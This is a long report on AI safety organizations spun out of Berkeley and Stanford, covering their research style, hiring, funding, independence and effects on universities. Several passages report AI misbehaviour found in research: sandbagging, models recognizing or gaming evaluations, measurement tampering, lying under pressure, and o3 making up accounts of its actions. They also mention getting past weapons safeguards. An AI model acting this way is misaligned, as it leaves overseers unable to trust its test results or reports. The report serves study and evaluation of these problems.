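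The basic rule is to start with the task that is likely to reveal a fatal problem soonest. Suppose a project needs two tasks to succeed. Task A is a familiar calculation that takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of working. Task B is a new idea that takes two hours and has a 65% chance. The researcher stops if either one fails, so the expected working time is

$$\text{A first: } 12 + 0.9 \times 2 = 13.8 \text{ hours}, \qquad \text{B first: } 2 + 0.65 \times 12 = 9.8 \text{ hours}.$$

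Starting with B saves four hours on average.

For longer projects, Steinhardt ranks tasks by how quickly they produce failures. If a task takes time $T$, succeeds with probability $p$ and is equally likely to run into trouble at any moment, its failure rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{T}.$$

This gives about 0.009 per hour for A and 0.215 for B, so B still comes first.

The ranking can change if a researcher discovers a failure only at the end of a task. A half-hour task with a 90% chance of success has a failure rate of 0.21 per hour, and a four-hour task with a 40% chance has a rate of 0.23, which puts the longer task slightly ahead. But if failures appear only at the end, the shorter task should come first because it risks wasting less time. Sorting tasks from highest to lowest $(1-p)/T$, where $p$ is the chance of success and $T$ is the length in hours, gives the right order. The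 value is 0.2 for the shorter task and 0.15 for the longer one. The same sort works for more than two tasks, although Steinhardt thought that case would require comparing every possible order.

Steinhardt warned that real estimates are much rougher than these invented numbers. His more practical advice was to look for a quick test of each risky part before doing the work. A researcher who needs a large dataset can inspect a few thousand examples first. Someone building a system with three parts can temporarily give one part an unfair advantage, such as the correct answers, to see how well the whole system could perform at best. A simple baseline shows how much of that performance is easy to get.

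Those are familiar habits in experimental machine learning, but the essay similarly advises theorists to look for a counterexample before trying to prove a result, which is very close to ARC's method. The same research judgment can therefore support either style, so it does not explain why Steinhardt chose experiments. He also presented the rule as a lesson from his own projects, so the essay shows that he learned it during his training, but not that an advisor taught it to him.

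### Other explanations

Donors may have preferred research with visible results, but they probably did not give the founders their methods, since Hendrycks and Gleave were running the same kinds of experiments before they founded their organizations. Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI, which did mathematical work, and MATS, whose first participants rewrote conceptual posts. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out money that would give a funder editorial control or forbid an area of research, but donors with strong preferences can still fund someone else. Donors may have had more influence on which organizations grew than on how the founders worked.

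The arrival of capable language models explains more of the change since about 2022. Transluce's methods need a model that can write and check explanations of another model. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, an essay on this approach, reports that an explainer trained from a small Llama model did better than GPT-4. ARC's evaluation team also needed capable language models to test. Their arrival cannot explain the earlier experiments, though, because Gleave was attacking simulated robots and Hendrycks was testing image classifiers in 2019.

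People who already like experiments may choose doctorates in machine learning, and this possibility is the hardest to rule out. The oldest paper on the Center for AI Safety's list is from October 2016, when Hendrycks was still an undergraduate. It proposed a simple baseline for detecting when a model has made a mistake or received an unfamiliar input, which other researchers could try to beat. He clearly had part of the style before he reached Berkeley. His doctorate may have strengthened it, but there are too few founders to separate the effect of training from the reasons they sought it.

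The research style most plausibly comes from machine learning as a field. A doctorate is one good way to learn it, but Redwood's example shows that people can also learn it in other ways.

### Problems that nobody can measure yet

Some critics worry that researchers who need a score will neglect dangers that nobody knows how to score. In ARC's diamond example, for instance, honesty matters most on the questions that people cannot check and so cannot score.

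Tests can also fail because of "sandbagging," in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. FAR.AI studied this through a game in which one team hid such models and another tried to find them. *All Publications* reports that the simpler methods could not reliably distinguish sandbagging from ordinary weakness. Extra training restored the hidden abilities, but it could also cause false alarms by improving models that were not sandbagging.

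Other evaluators have had similar problems. METR found in 2025 that GPT-5 and other models increasingly recognized evaluations, and in November 2026 that models' ability to do AI research was becoming harder to measure. According to the title of a 2025 post listed in Redwood Research's *Sitemap*, a Claude model's gaming of evaluations "seriously undermines" alignment tests. In the general press, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported on questions about the state of the science as AI companies expanded their work with outside evaluators.

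Defenders of the style reply that building a test can make a vague problem clear enough to work on. Imbue's introduction to a podcast interview, *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, describes MMLU as a measurement tool that helps researchers specify a problem. *Pragmatic AI Safety* makes a similar case for breaking distant goals into small tests.

The Center for AI Safety's MASK benchmark, released in March 2025, measures whether a model lies when someone pressures it to. Many earlier honesty tests mostly measured whether a model knew the facts. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest, a difference the earlier tests had hidden.

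Researchers can sometimes build a small version of even ARC's problem. In 2023 Redwood Research released benchmarks for detecting "measurement tampering," in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a task appear to have succeeded. These tests work because their designers know what happened. A detector that does well on them could still fail when an advanced system does something that no person can verify. The reply is therefore convincing for problems like lying under pressure, where researchers can find out what a model believes, but much less convincing for the systems ARC had in mind.

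The spinouts have done some conceptual work. In June 2026 Hendrycks published an essay on what survival and self-interest could mean for an AI that people can copy, pause or merge. Mathematical theory is scarcer. None of the 40 newest entries from the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI appears to be mainly a proof, although FAR.AI published theoretical work on reward functions in 2024. MATS recruits theory fellows from fields such as mathematics, theoretical physics and formal philosophy to work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work." That formalization has to happen before anyone can write a benchmark.

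## Whom the organizations hire

An organization that runs experiments can keep its style by hiring people who already work that way. The Center for AI Safety does this openly, stating in its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Scientist*, that people with a mainly theoretical background are generally not a strong fit.

### Who works there

FAR.AI publishes the fullest staff list. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, in an undated version that appears to be from 2026, names 43 employees, of whom 20 are technical staff, eight run events and programs, seven work in operations, four in communications and four in leadership. Job boards in 2026 listed about 25 employees at the Center for AI Safety and about 20 at Transluce, but papers, profiles and a Center for AI Safety funding proposal identify only a few of their researchers.

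The table counts those researchers, FAR.AI's technical staff, and the founders who lead research.

| | Center for AI Safety | FAR.AI | Transluce | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers identified | 5 | 21 | 4 | 30 |
| Doctorate, finished or in progress | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Doctorate unknown | 3 | 17 | 1 | 21 |
| Known to have studied or worked at Berkeley or Stanford | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The share with doctoral training could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, because 21 of the 30 people are unclassified. Nobody in the table is a confirmed MATS alum, but that is only weak evidence that none of them attended, because a short biography may leave out a three-month fellowship.

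The confirmed cases do show that the founders' universities are not typical of the people they hire. Three of the four people with a Berkeley or Stanford connection are founders: Hendrycks, Gleave and Steinhardt. The fourth is FAR.AI's Chris Cundy, who earned a doctorate at Stanford and had worked at CHAI, according to FAR.AI's *Chris Cundy*. The other hires with known doctoral training came from elsewhere:

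- Steven Basart of the Center for AI Safety has a doctorate from Chicago.
- Lars Yencken of FAR.AI earned one in computational linguistics at Melbourne and was head of engineering at Our World in Data (FAR.AI's *Lars Yencken*).
- Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI, who beat the Go programs, was a doctoral candidate at McGill when he wrote the biography on his website, *Kellin Pelrine*.
- Daniel Johnson of Transluce did his doctoral research at Toronto (Johnson, in *Daniel D. Johnson*).

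Including Jason Koeller would change this picture slightly. He has a FAR.AI staff profile but is not on the team list, and he holds a Berkeley doctorate in theoretical physics. The profile, *Jason Koeller*, also describes his years running software and machine learning at a battery startup and a research fellowship at Anthropic.

### What applicants need

The Center for AI Safety's hiring requirements are the most academic. In mid-2026 it wanted applicants with several papers at leading machine learning conferences or real contributions at a leading AI company. It gave less weight to workshop papers and papers in many journals. A few months earlier, it had asked for only one conference paper in its advertisement *Research Engineer*, but the later advertisement also covered research scientists, who might be expected to have more.

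For its fall 2026 internship, the Center for AI Safety accepted only enrolled students and asked for at least one paper at a top conference. It would consider exceptional candidates without the usual degree, but they still needed a strong publication record. That record is much easier to build in a good research group, so the center depends on universities for the first round of selection.

FAR.AI relies more on its own tests. Its *Research Scientist* (2026) calls for a doctorate or several years of research experience, but does not require papers and welcomes "unconventional backgrounds." Applicants take a 72-minute programming test, have two interviews and then do a paid work trial of up to a week.

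Transluce wants researchers with deep knowledge of some area of machine learning and strong programming skills. Its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* (2026) mentions neither degrees nor papers. *Our Purpose* adds that the organization especially looks for a record in AI research and experience releasing products at scale. Product experience makes sense because Transluce's researchers build software for other people to use. In 2026 Transluce was also recruiting a product engineer who had worked with customers.

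| | Center for AI Safety | FAR.AI | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Several at top conferences, or work at a leading AI company | Not listed | Not listed |
| Engineering | Can run and debug experiments | Timed programming test | Strong programming, including system design |
| Product experience | Not listed | Not listed | Wanted |
| Subject knowledge | Experimental machine learning, preferably in safety | Machine learning research; new safety ideas welcome | Deep knowledge of one area of machine learning |
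| Annual pay | $140,000–$200,000 | $120,000–$190,000 | $250,000–$500,000 |

FAR.AI's pay range comes from an earlier *Research Scientist* advertisement, so it may have risen since. Even so, Transluce's lowest salary was well above the highest at the other two organizations.

### From contract engineers to permanent staff

In 2022, FAR.AI, then called the Fund for Alignment Research, started its contract engineers on one of three subjects: learning from human feedback, language models, or attacks on systems such as KataGo. They could work as few as 20 hours a week, and FAR promised them mentorship and connections to researchers at several laboratories.

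By 2026 FAR.AI was hiring permanent staff and inviting senior researchers to propose research directions. It still trains its engineers through code review, pair programming and regular individual meetings, according to its *Research Engineer* job posting, and engineers help write up results and are credited as authors. But for research on deception, robustness and interpretability, FAR.AI was looking for more senior people. The pay range for scientists was close to what a contract engineer could have earned working full-time in 2022.

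### Transluce looks beyond machine learning

In April 2026 Transluce advertised for a researcher in child safety and mental health. Suitable backgrounds included psychology, public health and social data science. The researcher would study how chatbots affect vulnerable users, run studies with human participants, and work with clinicians and the people affected. The researcher would need to be able to modify existing evaluation software, for example by adapting the simulated users that talk to a chatbot, but would not need to be "a pure ML engineer."

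Transluce set the same pay for this role as for machine learning researchers, which suggests that it did not regard the role as a supporting one. A machine learning researcher can count how often a chatbot gives a certain kind of answer, but may not know whether that answer would harm a distressed teenager.

Outside demand probably contributed to the change. Transluce's advertisement for an *AI Behavior Engineer*, posted the same day, describes work for governments and civil society groups, including tests of harmful manipulation for the EU AI Office. These clients have questions that publishing conference papers does not prepare someone to answer.

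### The researchers that employers lack

MATS interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and other experts in early 2024 to learn what kinds of people the field needed. In their report, yams, Jones and colleagues, in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), described three types, while noting that few people fit only one:

| Type | Main strength | Example given | How employers can recognize one |
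|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Original ideas that link theory and experiments | Paul Christiano | Long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks |
| Iterator | Running many experiments quickly and learning from them | Dan Hendrycks | Papers, code and timed programming tests |
| Amplifier | Managing people and projects, and communicating | Most staff at field-building organizations, including MATS | Management experience |

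Organizations with fewer than 10 staff and the safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted Iterators, while organizations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Few employers wanted Connectors, because a small organization usually forms around one founder's ideas and needs people to carry them out. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" who "don't actually have very good ideas." Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, but valued Connectors more than the companies or small nonprofits did.

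MATS's update to that report, by John Teichman, draws on 23 interviews from late 2025. Employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. Employers most lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. An organization with money for five junior researchers may have nobody with time to train them, so it waits to hire one person who needs little help.

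MATS chose whom to interview, and neither report gives a count of answers for most findings. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked. MATS also has an interest in the results, since it supplies Iterators and supervised experience. But MATS had no obvious reason to invent employers' complaint that three-month fellowships are often too short to reveal who can work independently.

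Two other surveys suggest that the shortages extend well beyond research. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported that leaders had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyzed three years of advertisements on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Research skills appeared in 47% of the 440 postings from nonprofits and other nongovernmental organizations, policy skills in 30%, and outreach skills in 21%. Research skills appeared in only 9% of postings for leadership jobs at all types of employer. The spinouts' founders are unusual in this respect, since most are researchers who became managers.

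Far more people are trying to enter the field than these organizations can employ. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a forum post, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and Transluce have fewer than 100 employees combined. If all three doubled in size within a year and hired only fellows, they would hire about 4% of that group.

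### Ways in

Basart and Mantas Mazeika came to the Center for AI Safety by the oldest route, working with a founder before the organization existed. FAR.AI also has personal ties among its people. Pelrine co-wrote the KataGo paper with Gleave, and FAR.AI lists one of Pelrine's doctoral supervisors, Jean-François Godbout, as a collaborator.

Transluce could also recruit students from the research group Steinhardt still has at Berkeley, but the two Transluce hires in the table had other backgrounds. Johnson came from Toronto, and Neil Chowdhury had worked on safety at OpenAI. Two people are too few to show how often Transluce hires Steinhardt's students.

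Fellowships and internships let an organization observe someone before offering a job. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer Intern (Fall 2025)* invites interns to see the position as the start of a "long-term collaboration." Transluce supervises fellows through MATS, with looser requirements than for its research jobs. MATS's *Transluce* calls for strong software engineers or talented researchers and lists machine learning experience as a bonus. Fellows have more than two hours of individual meetings a week, which gives mentors time to see how they respond when an experiment fails.

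Some researchers enter the field through industry and volunteer work. Long Phan joined the Center for AI Safety in 2023 after interning at Samsung and Twitter and doing volunteer research with Hugging Face, according to The Org's *Long Phan*.

FAR.AI's work trial is the most open of these routes because applicants don't need to know anyone there or complete a fellowship first. It requires a free week, which is harder for someone with a full-time job to find, but FAR.AI says it may find another way to assess people who can't take part.

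### Is this a closed network?

These routes arguably favor people whom Bay Area researchers already know. In MATS's late-2025 interviews, "the dominant hiring signal" was having worked with a candidate or having a recommendation from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Zurek notes that employers fill many positions without advertising them. The Center for AI Safety pays $1,500 for referring a successful candidate. Both it and Transluce expect researchers to work in San Francisco.

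The geographical part of the objection is weaker. FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries and sponsors visas for people who want to work in Berkeley or Singapore. It also tells applicants that emailing a résumé will have no effect, which removes one small advantage of knowing whom to write to. The doctorates from Chicago, Melbourne and Toronto also suggest that the organizations recruit beyond the Bay Area. But people who live elsewhere can still belong to the network, as Pelrine did in Montreal through his work with FAR.AI.

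Employers reply that they need to see people work because research skill is hard to judge from a résumé. An invented example shows why a recommendation is so useful to them. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and a work trial passes 80% of the good applicants and 20% of the others. Eight good applicants and 18 weaker ones pass, so only 31% of those who pass would do well:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 10}{0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 90} = \frac{8}{26} \approx 31\%.$$

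If a trusted colleague's recommendation is as accurate as the trial and independent of it, the figure rises to 64% for people who pass the trial and are recommended. It stays at 31% for an equally good applicant whom no trusted colleague knows. An employer that uses the best information available can therefore favor insiders without meaning to.

This reply is strongest for Connectors, whom even experts have trouble recognizing. It is weaker for Iterators, the type the spinouts mostly seem to want, because yams and colleagues thought papers, code and programming tests identify them fairly well. However, in MATS's own selection data, a coding test did not predict how highly mentors later rated fellows. Employers probably need some evidence from direct work, but it need not come from someone they already know.

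Employers have suggested two changes that could help outsiders. One is a four-week trial used only for hiring, which they thought could assess four to five times as many people as a fellowship. The other is a standard form on which mentors rate fellows' judgment, speed, communication and independence. The form would help fellows without well-known contacts more than people who never got into a fellowship, and employers would still have to decide whether to trust mentors they had never heard of.

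## Nonprofit or company: funding and independence

Transluce can offer a researcher up to $500,000 a year but no shares, because a charity has no owners. Its founders can't sell it or keep its profits either. Founders in the United States usually choose among three legal forms:

| | Charity | Public benefit corporation | Ordinary company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Donors, grants and fees | Investors and customers | Investors and customers |
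| Owners | None | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Founder's reward | Reasonable pay | Pay and shares | Pay and shares |
| Directors' duty | Serve the charitable purpose | Balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects | Serve the company and its shareholders |
| If it closes | Remaining assets stay in charitable use | Shareholders get what is left after debts | Shareholders get what is left after debts |

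The public benefit duty is hard to enforce. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can sue over it, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares.

Founders who choose a nonprofit over a company give up equity more than salary. Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, which reproduces the first tax filing of the Center for AI Safety, shows that Dan Hendrycks earned $119,465 in 2022, when the center was less than nine months old. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists the executive director's base salary as $321,000 in a 2024 filing. Adam Gleave received about $150,000 from FAR.AI in 2023, according to Lucidodata's *FAR AI INC*. A founder who owned 20% of a company that sold for $100 million would receive $20 million before tax, though few startups reach such a sale.

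### Who pays the nonprofits

American charities publish a yearly tax form, Form 990, with their revenue and highest salaries, but they can leave out their donors' names. Outsiders have to look for donors in the filings of the foundations that fund the charities, which misses individual donors and often turns up only an intermediary.

| | Latest revenue or fundraising figure | Main known donors |
|---|---|---|
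| Center for AI Safety | Revenue of $10.2 million in a 2024 filing | Good Ventures, in 2023 |
| FAR.AI | Revenue of $8.1 million in 2023; over $30 million in commitments in 2025 | Coefficient Giving and four others |
| Transluce | Fundraising target of $11 million in late 2025 | Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI |

Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles funders' filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to the center in 2023 and 2024, 71% of it from Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it funds many of the grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI nonprofit gave the center $333,333 for safety research.

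That support came in three grants. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5,160,000 in November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records $4,025,729 in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* records a final $1,866,559 to cover about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support.

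The center clearly found other money, since it still had about 25 employees in 2026, but the sources are harder to determine. Grantable identifies only $2.3 million in grants for 2024, and $1.1 million of that came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on other people's donations.

FAR.AI presents its funding as diverse. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it names five principal supporters:

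- Coefficient Giving.
- Schmidt Sciences, whose grant supports research on AI deception and disinformation.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy paid to set up.
- The AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support it, along with Schmidt Sciences, Tallinn and others, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

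The five names therefore represent fewer than five independent sources. FAR.AI did not publish how much each promised. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists $15.4 million in grants for 2025, of which $14.4 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust, another intermediary. Coefficient Giving used the same trust that year to send money to MATS, so Coefficient may also be the source of the $14.4 million, but the filing data doesn't confirm this.

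FAR.AI also makes grants. Its grants page, *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*, describes a $12 million program paid for by Open Philanthropy. Some of FAR.AI's income therefore goes to other researchers, who depend on the same donor without dealing with it directly.

MATS is the most dependent on major donors, with Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplying about 96% of the cash donations it lists for 2025. The center's experience suggests that an organization can survive losing such a donor, but the center had a year's notice and a well-known founder.

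### The FTX grant

The Center for AI Safety's first big donor was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX gave the center $6.5 million between May and September 2022, nearly 98% of the $6,658,500 the center received in contributions that year. FTX went bankrupt that November.

The center had spent very little of the FTX money when FTX failed. It spent $816,760 in 2022 and ended the year with $5.9 million in cash, enough to repay about 90% of what FTX had given it. Open Philanthropy awarded its $5.16 million grant the same month FTX went bankrupt. The grant description doesn't mention FTX, but with the cash and the grant together, the center could have repaid everything and kept operating.

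In October 2023, FTX's new managers told a court that they were seeking documents about the payments and that the center had rejected their request, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

Other recipients gave their grants back. In *Funding from FTX*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said its decision was easy because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It returned the grant, less expenses, in 2024. BERI reached a settlement and announced it in *BERI returns all FTX funds*. Both of ARC's reasons seem to have applied to the center at the end of 2022.

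It is unclear whether the center repaid anything. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a forum post, explains that the deadline for suing grant recipients passed in November 2024. Recipients who had already been sued, or had agreed to extend the deadline, could still have to repay money. The center could have settled before the deadline, so its expiry doesn't show that the center kept the money.

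### Transluce's disclosure

Transluce gives the most detailed public account of money from people at AI companies. In its independence policy, last updated on November 3, 2026, it reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received no revenue from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

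These are large shares. For an organization with an $11 million budget, 32% would be about $3.5 million, enough to pay seven to 14 researchers at the salaries advertised by Transluce, which has about 20 employees.

Transluce wants to rely less on donations. *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, its fundraising page from about December 2025, puts earned revenue at roughly 20% of its funding. Transluce also argued there that donations let it serve the public interest "even when commercial incentives diverge." That is a good argument for donations over sales to AI companies, but it is weaker when the donors' wealth depends on those companies.

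Transluce's policy goes beyond refusing money that comes with editorial control:

- Transluce holds no shares in AI developers.
- Employees with a significant financial interest in a developer may not evaluate its systems.
- Published evaluations must disclose money from the developer, its immediate competitors or either one's employees.

The rule about competitors is especially useful because someone reading a harsh Transluce report on an OpenAI model should know that employees of OpenAI's main rival are among Transluce's largest donors.

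None of these rules removes the wish to keep donors happy. If people at one company supply a share $s$ of an evaluator's revenue and withdraw a fraction $d$ of their gifts after a critical report, the evaluator loses $s \times d$ of its revenue. If Anthropic employees withdrew half of their gifts, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue, and three people might lose their jobs. Staff could notice this risk even if nobody at Anthropic made a threat.

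The number of donors also matters, because two people are more likely than two hundred to all stop giving at once. Transluce reports the share of its funding that came from each company's employees, but not how many employees gave. It also counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated, so the 32% would exclude a gift from an early Anthropic employee who had left the company but still held a fortune in its stock.

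FAR.AI sets a stricter limit on money from AI developers. Under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*, for-profit developers, or charities acting on their behalf, may supply at most 10% of its yearly revenue. But the cap's wording does not mention employees' personal gifts, which make up all of the 38% at Transluce. FAR.AI also charges companies market rates where practical, so that donors don't subsidize them. It accepts confidentiality agreements that often prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, though it keeps the right to comment on public ones.

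Transluce could reduce the problem by capping the share of its funding that comes from any one company's employees and publishing the number of donors. With a cap, it would have to replace $2 million or more a year, which is difficult for a small charity. Its current rules usefully let readers allow for the conflict, but they don't remove it. The remaining conflict matters for the pilot at OpenAI, where Transluce will be judging a competitor of its biggest donors' employer.

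### Do safety groups go easy on Anthropic?

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had grown too close to AI companies. The movement's donors pay for much of AI safety research. The article appeared the day after the Center for AI Safety's MisAnthropic Statement, in AI Frontiers, a magazine the center launched.

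A more specific charge is that safety groups avoid criticizing Anthropic because they fear losing money. Groups could plausibly have this motive even if none of their donors work at Anthropic, because some donors have invested in the company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. Three of FAR.AI's five main supporters are philanthropies that these men fund. Some of these investors may have since sold or given away their shares.

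More money of this kind is probably coming. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, estimates AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. A safety group that lowered Anthropic's share price could therefore reduce its own future funding.

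The evidence on whether funding limits these groups' independence is mixed. The center organized the harshest public attack on Anthropic, but it had less to lose because Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting it three years earlier. Redwood Research is a better example of independence. It has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and in 2025 it publicly criticized the reliability of alignment tests on a Claude model.

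Transluce's best-known critical findings concern OpenAI, while its software helped with the safety analysis of Anthropic's Claude 4. Before OpenAI released its o3 model, Transluce found that o3's output often included made-up accounts of actions taken for users. It also reported on GPT-4o and mental health. Transluce had early access to o3, which is a simpler explanation for the o3 report than favoritism toward Anthropic. Transluce also says it found ways around the safeguards against dangerous weapons information in every leading system it tested.

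FAR.AI's results don't fit the charge very well either, since its July 2026 tests were equally favorable to Anthropic and OpenAI. A group that says little about Anthropic may think the company is more careful than its rivals, or may want to keep its access to Anthropic's models. Outsiders couldn't distinguish either motive from fear of losing donors. The evidence shows that criticism is possible, but doesn't show whether it would be more frequent if the money came from elsewhere.

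### Founders who chose companies

Researchers from the same universities have also started companies, mostly when they had a product customers would buy. Virtue AI sells businesses automated attacks that test their AI systems, and filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. Its four founders are professors: Dawn Song of Berkeley, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, and Bo Li, the chief executive, who was a postdoc at Berkeley before teaching in Illinois. They founded the company in 2024 and announced in April 2025 that they had raised $30 million in two rounds led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Walden Catalyst.

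That is about as much as FAR.AI secured from donors in the same year. Li, Song and Koyejo had earlier worked together on DecodingTrust, a benchmark for the trustworthiness of language models, which is similar to the nonprofits' research. The funding differs because a bank benefits directly from protecting its own chatbot and will pay for it, whereas no single customer has much reason to pay for a free database of neuron descriptions.

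Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford postdoc, started Ought as a nonprofit in 2017 to study how people and machines could answer hard questions by breaking them into smaller ones. Ought then built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers. In September 2023, Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who had helped run Ought, turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation with $9 million from investors. The company raised another $22 million in February 2025.

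Elicit's move from the nonprofit Ought to a public benefit corporation made sense because subscriptions could cover the product's costs. It also changed whom the founders answer to. Ought's donors could ask whether Elicit was improving human reasoning. Elicit's investors can accept that goal and still want the company to pursue whichever customers pay most, such as drug companies. Directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse, but they don't have to.

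Gray Swan AI has looser ties to Berkeley and Stanford. It came mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, where Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson are professors and Andy Zou was their doctoral student. Kolter has a Stanford doctorate, and Zou had worked on the MMLU benchmark with Hendrycks at Berkeley. Kolter, Fredrikson and Zou had helped develop GCG, a method for automatically generating attacks on chatbots, before the company's public launch in July 2024. Hendrycks was also a co-founder and held a stake in the company.

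At the time, the center's Action Fund was sponsoring SB 1047. Opponents pointed out that Gray Swan sold testing to AI developers and might gain customers from the bill's yearly audits. Hendrycks gave up the stake that month and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own investments in AI.

The complaint was reasonable, because a law's sponsor should not profit from the demand the law creates. But it did not show that he supported the bill for money. He had been writing about AI risk for years before Gray Swan existed, and he kept supporting the bill after he no longer stood to profit from it. It was also fair of him to challenge the investors, who had stakes of their own, but his stake was still a conflict of interest.

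Hendrycks could end this conflict by giving up one asset, which is much easier than replacing a third of a charity's revenue. Kolter is still in a similar position. He is a senior adviser to Gray Swan, and in 2024 he joined OpenAI's board and became chair of its safety and security committee. The committee's view of how much testing a model needs could affect demand for what Gray Swan sells.

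## Whether universities lose safety faculty

An outside job can cost a university some of a professor's time. For that to count as a real loss, three things have to be true:

- The professor leaves or does less at the university.
- Nobody else fills the gap.
- Teaching, supervision or open research falls as a result.

A professor's job title doesn't show how much the university has lost. A professor can keep the title but stop taking students, or can run an organization and give up mainly committee work and weekends.

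Most of the spinouts took no professor with them. The two professors behind SERI stayed at Stanford when MATS left, and both still appear on *Our People*, the staff list of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which is a university center separate from Dan Hendrycks's nonprofit. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce is therefore the main test of whether universities lose safety faculty. Three of his Berkeley colleagues have other kinds of outside roles and offer a comparison.

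### Steinhardt at Berkeley

Berkeley probably gave Steinhardt tenure at about the time he was setting up Transluce. Schmidt Sciences introduced him as an assistant professor in 2023, and SCAI introduced him as an associate professor, a rank that normally comes with tenure at the University of California, in April 2025. The Hertz Foundation also lists him as an associate professor, but his undated MATS biography lists him as an assistant professor. The simplest explanation is that Berkeley promoted him by April 2025 and nobody updated the MATS page.

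Neither SCAI nor the Hertz Foundation mentions a leave of absence, but Steinhardt may well have reduced duties. University policy generally limits a full-time professor to 39 days of outside professional work in the academic year, about one day a week, and it would be hard to run an organization of 20 people in that time.

Steinhardt still has doctoral students. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) lists 48 recent Berkeley theses, including Alexander Pan's *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, which Steinhardt alone advised. Pan was already writing papers with him in 2021, so Pan's degree mostly reflects the years before Transluce.

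Steinhardt may still be recruiting students, though possibly fewer than before. In April 2026, Yaowen Ye's homepage still described Ye as a first-year student advised by Steinhardt and Stuart Russell. If the page was up to date, Ye started in autumn 2025, almost a year after Transluce's launch.

Steinhardt's publications are easier to count. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists his papers at the three largest machine learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. ICML's submission deadline falls around the end of January, NeurIPS's in May and ICLR's around the end of September, for a conference the next spring. The table groups the papers by year of submission. The first full year after Transluce's launch is 2025.

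| Year submitted | ICML | NeurIPS | ICLR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 2023 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 2024 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The three earlier years averaged 10.3 papers. If papers appear independently at that rate, the yearly total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10.3}$, or about 3.2, so eight papers in a year is within normal variation. Two of the eight also have co-authors from Transluce. Excluding them leaves six, which is low, but chance alone would produce six or fewer in about one year in nine.

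Papers also lag behind the research. Some of the work submitted in January 2025 must have begun before the launch. The number of 2025 papers falls over the year from five to two to one, which could be the start of a real decline or the result of an incomplete list of papers from the 2026 conference. The 2026 submissions will be more informative.

Teaching is the hardest part to trace. The course page for DS102, *Data, Inference, and Decisions*, lists Steinhardt and Moritz Hardt as the main instructors of the data science course in spring 2020. That was before Transluce, and the page doesn't show what Steinhardt has taught since. Hardt later left Berkeley for a Max Planck institute in Germany, a clearer loss than anything on record for Steinhardt.

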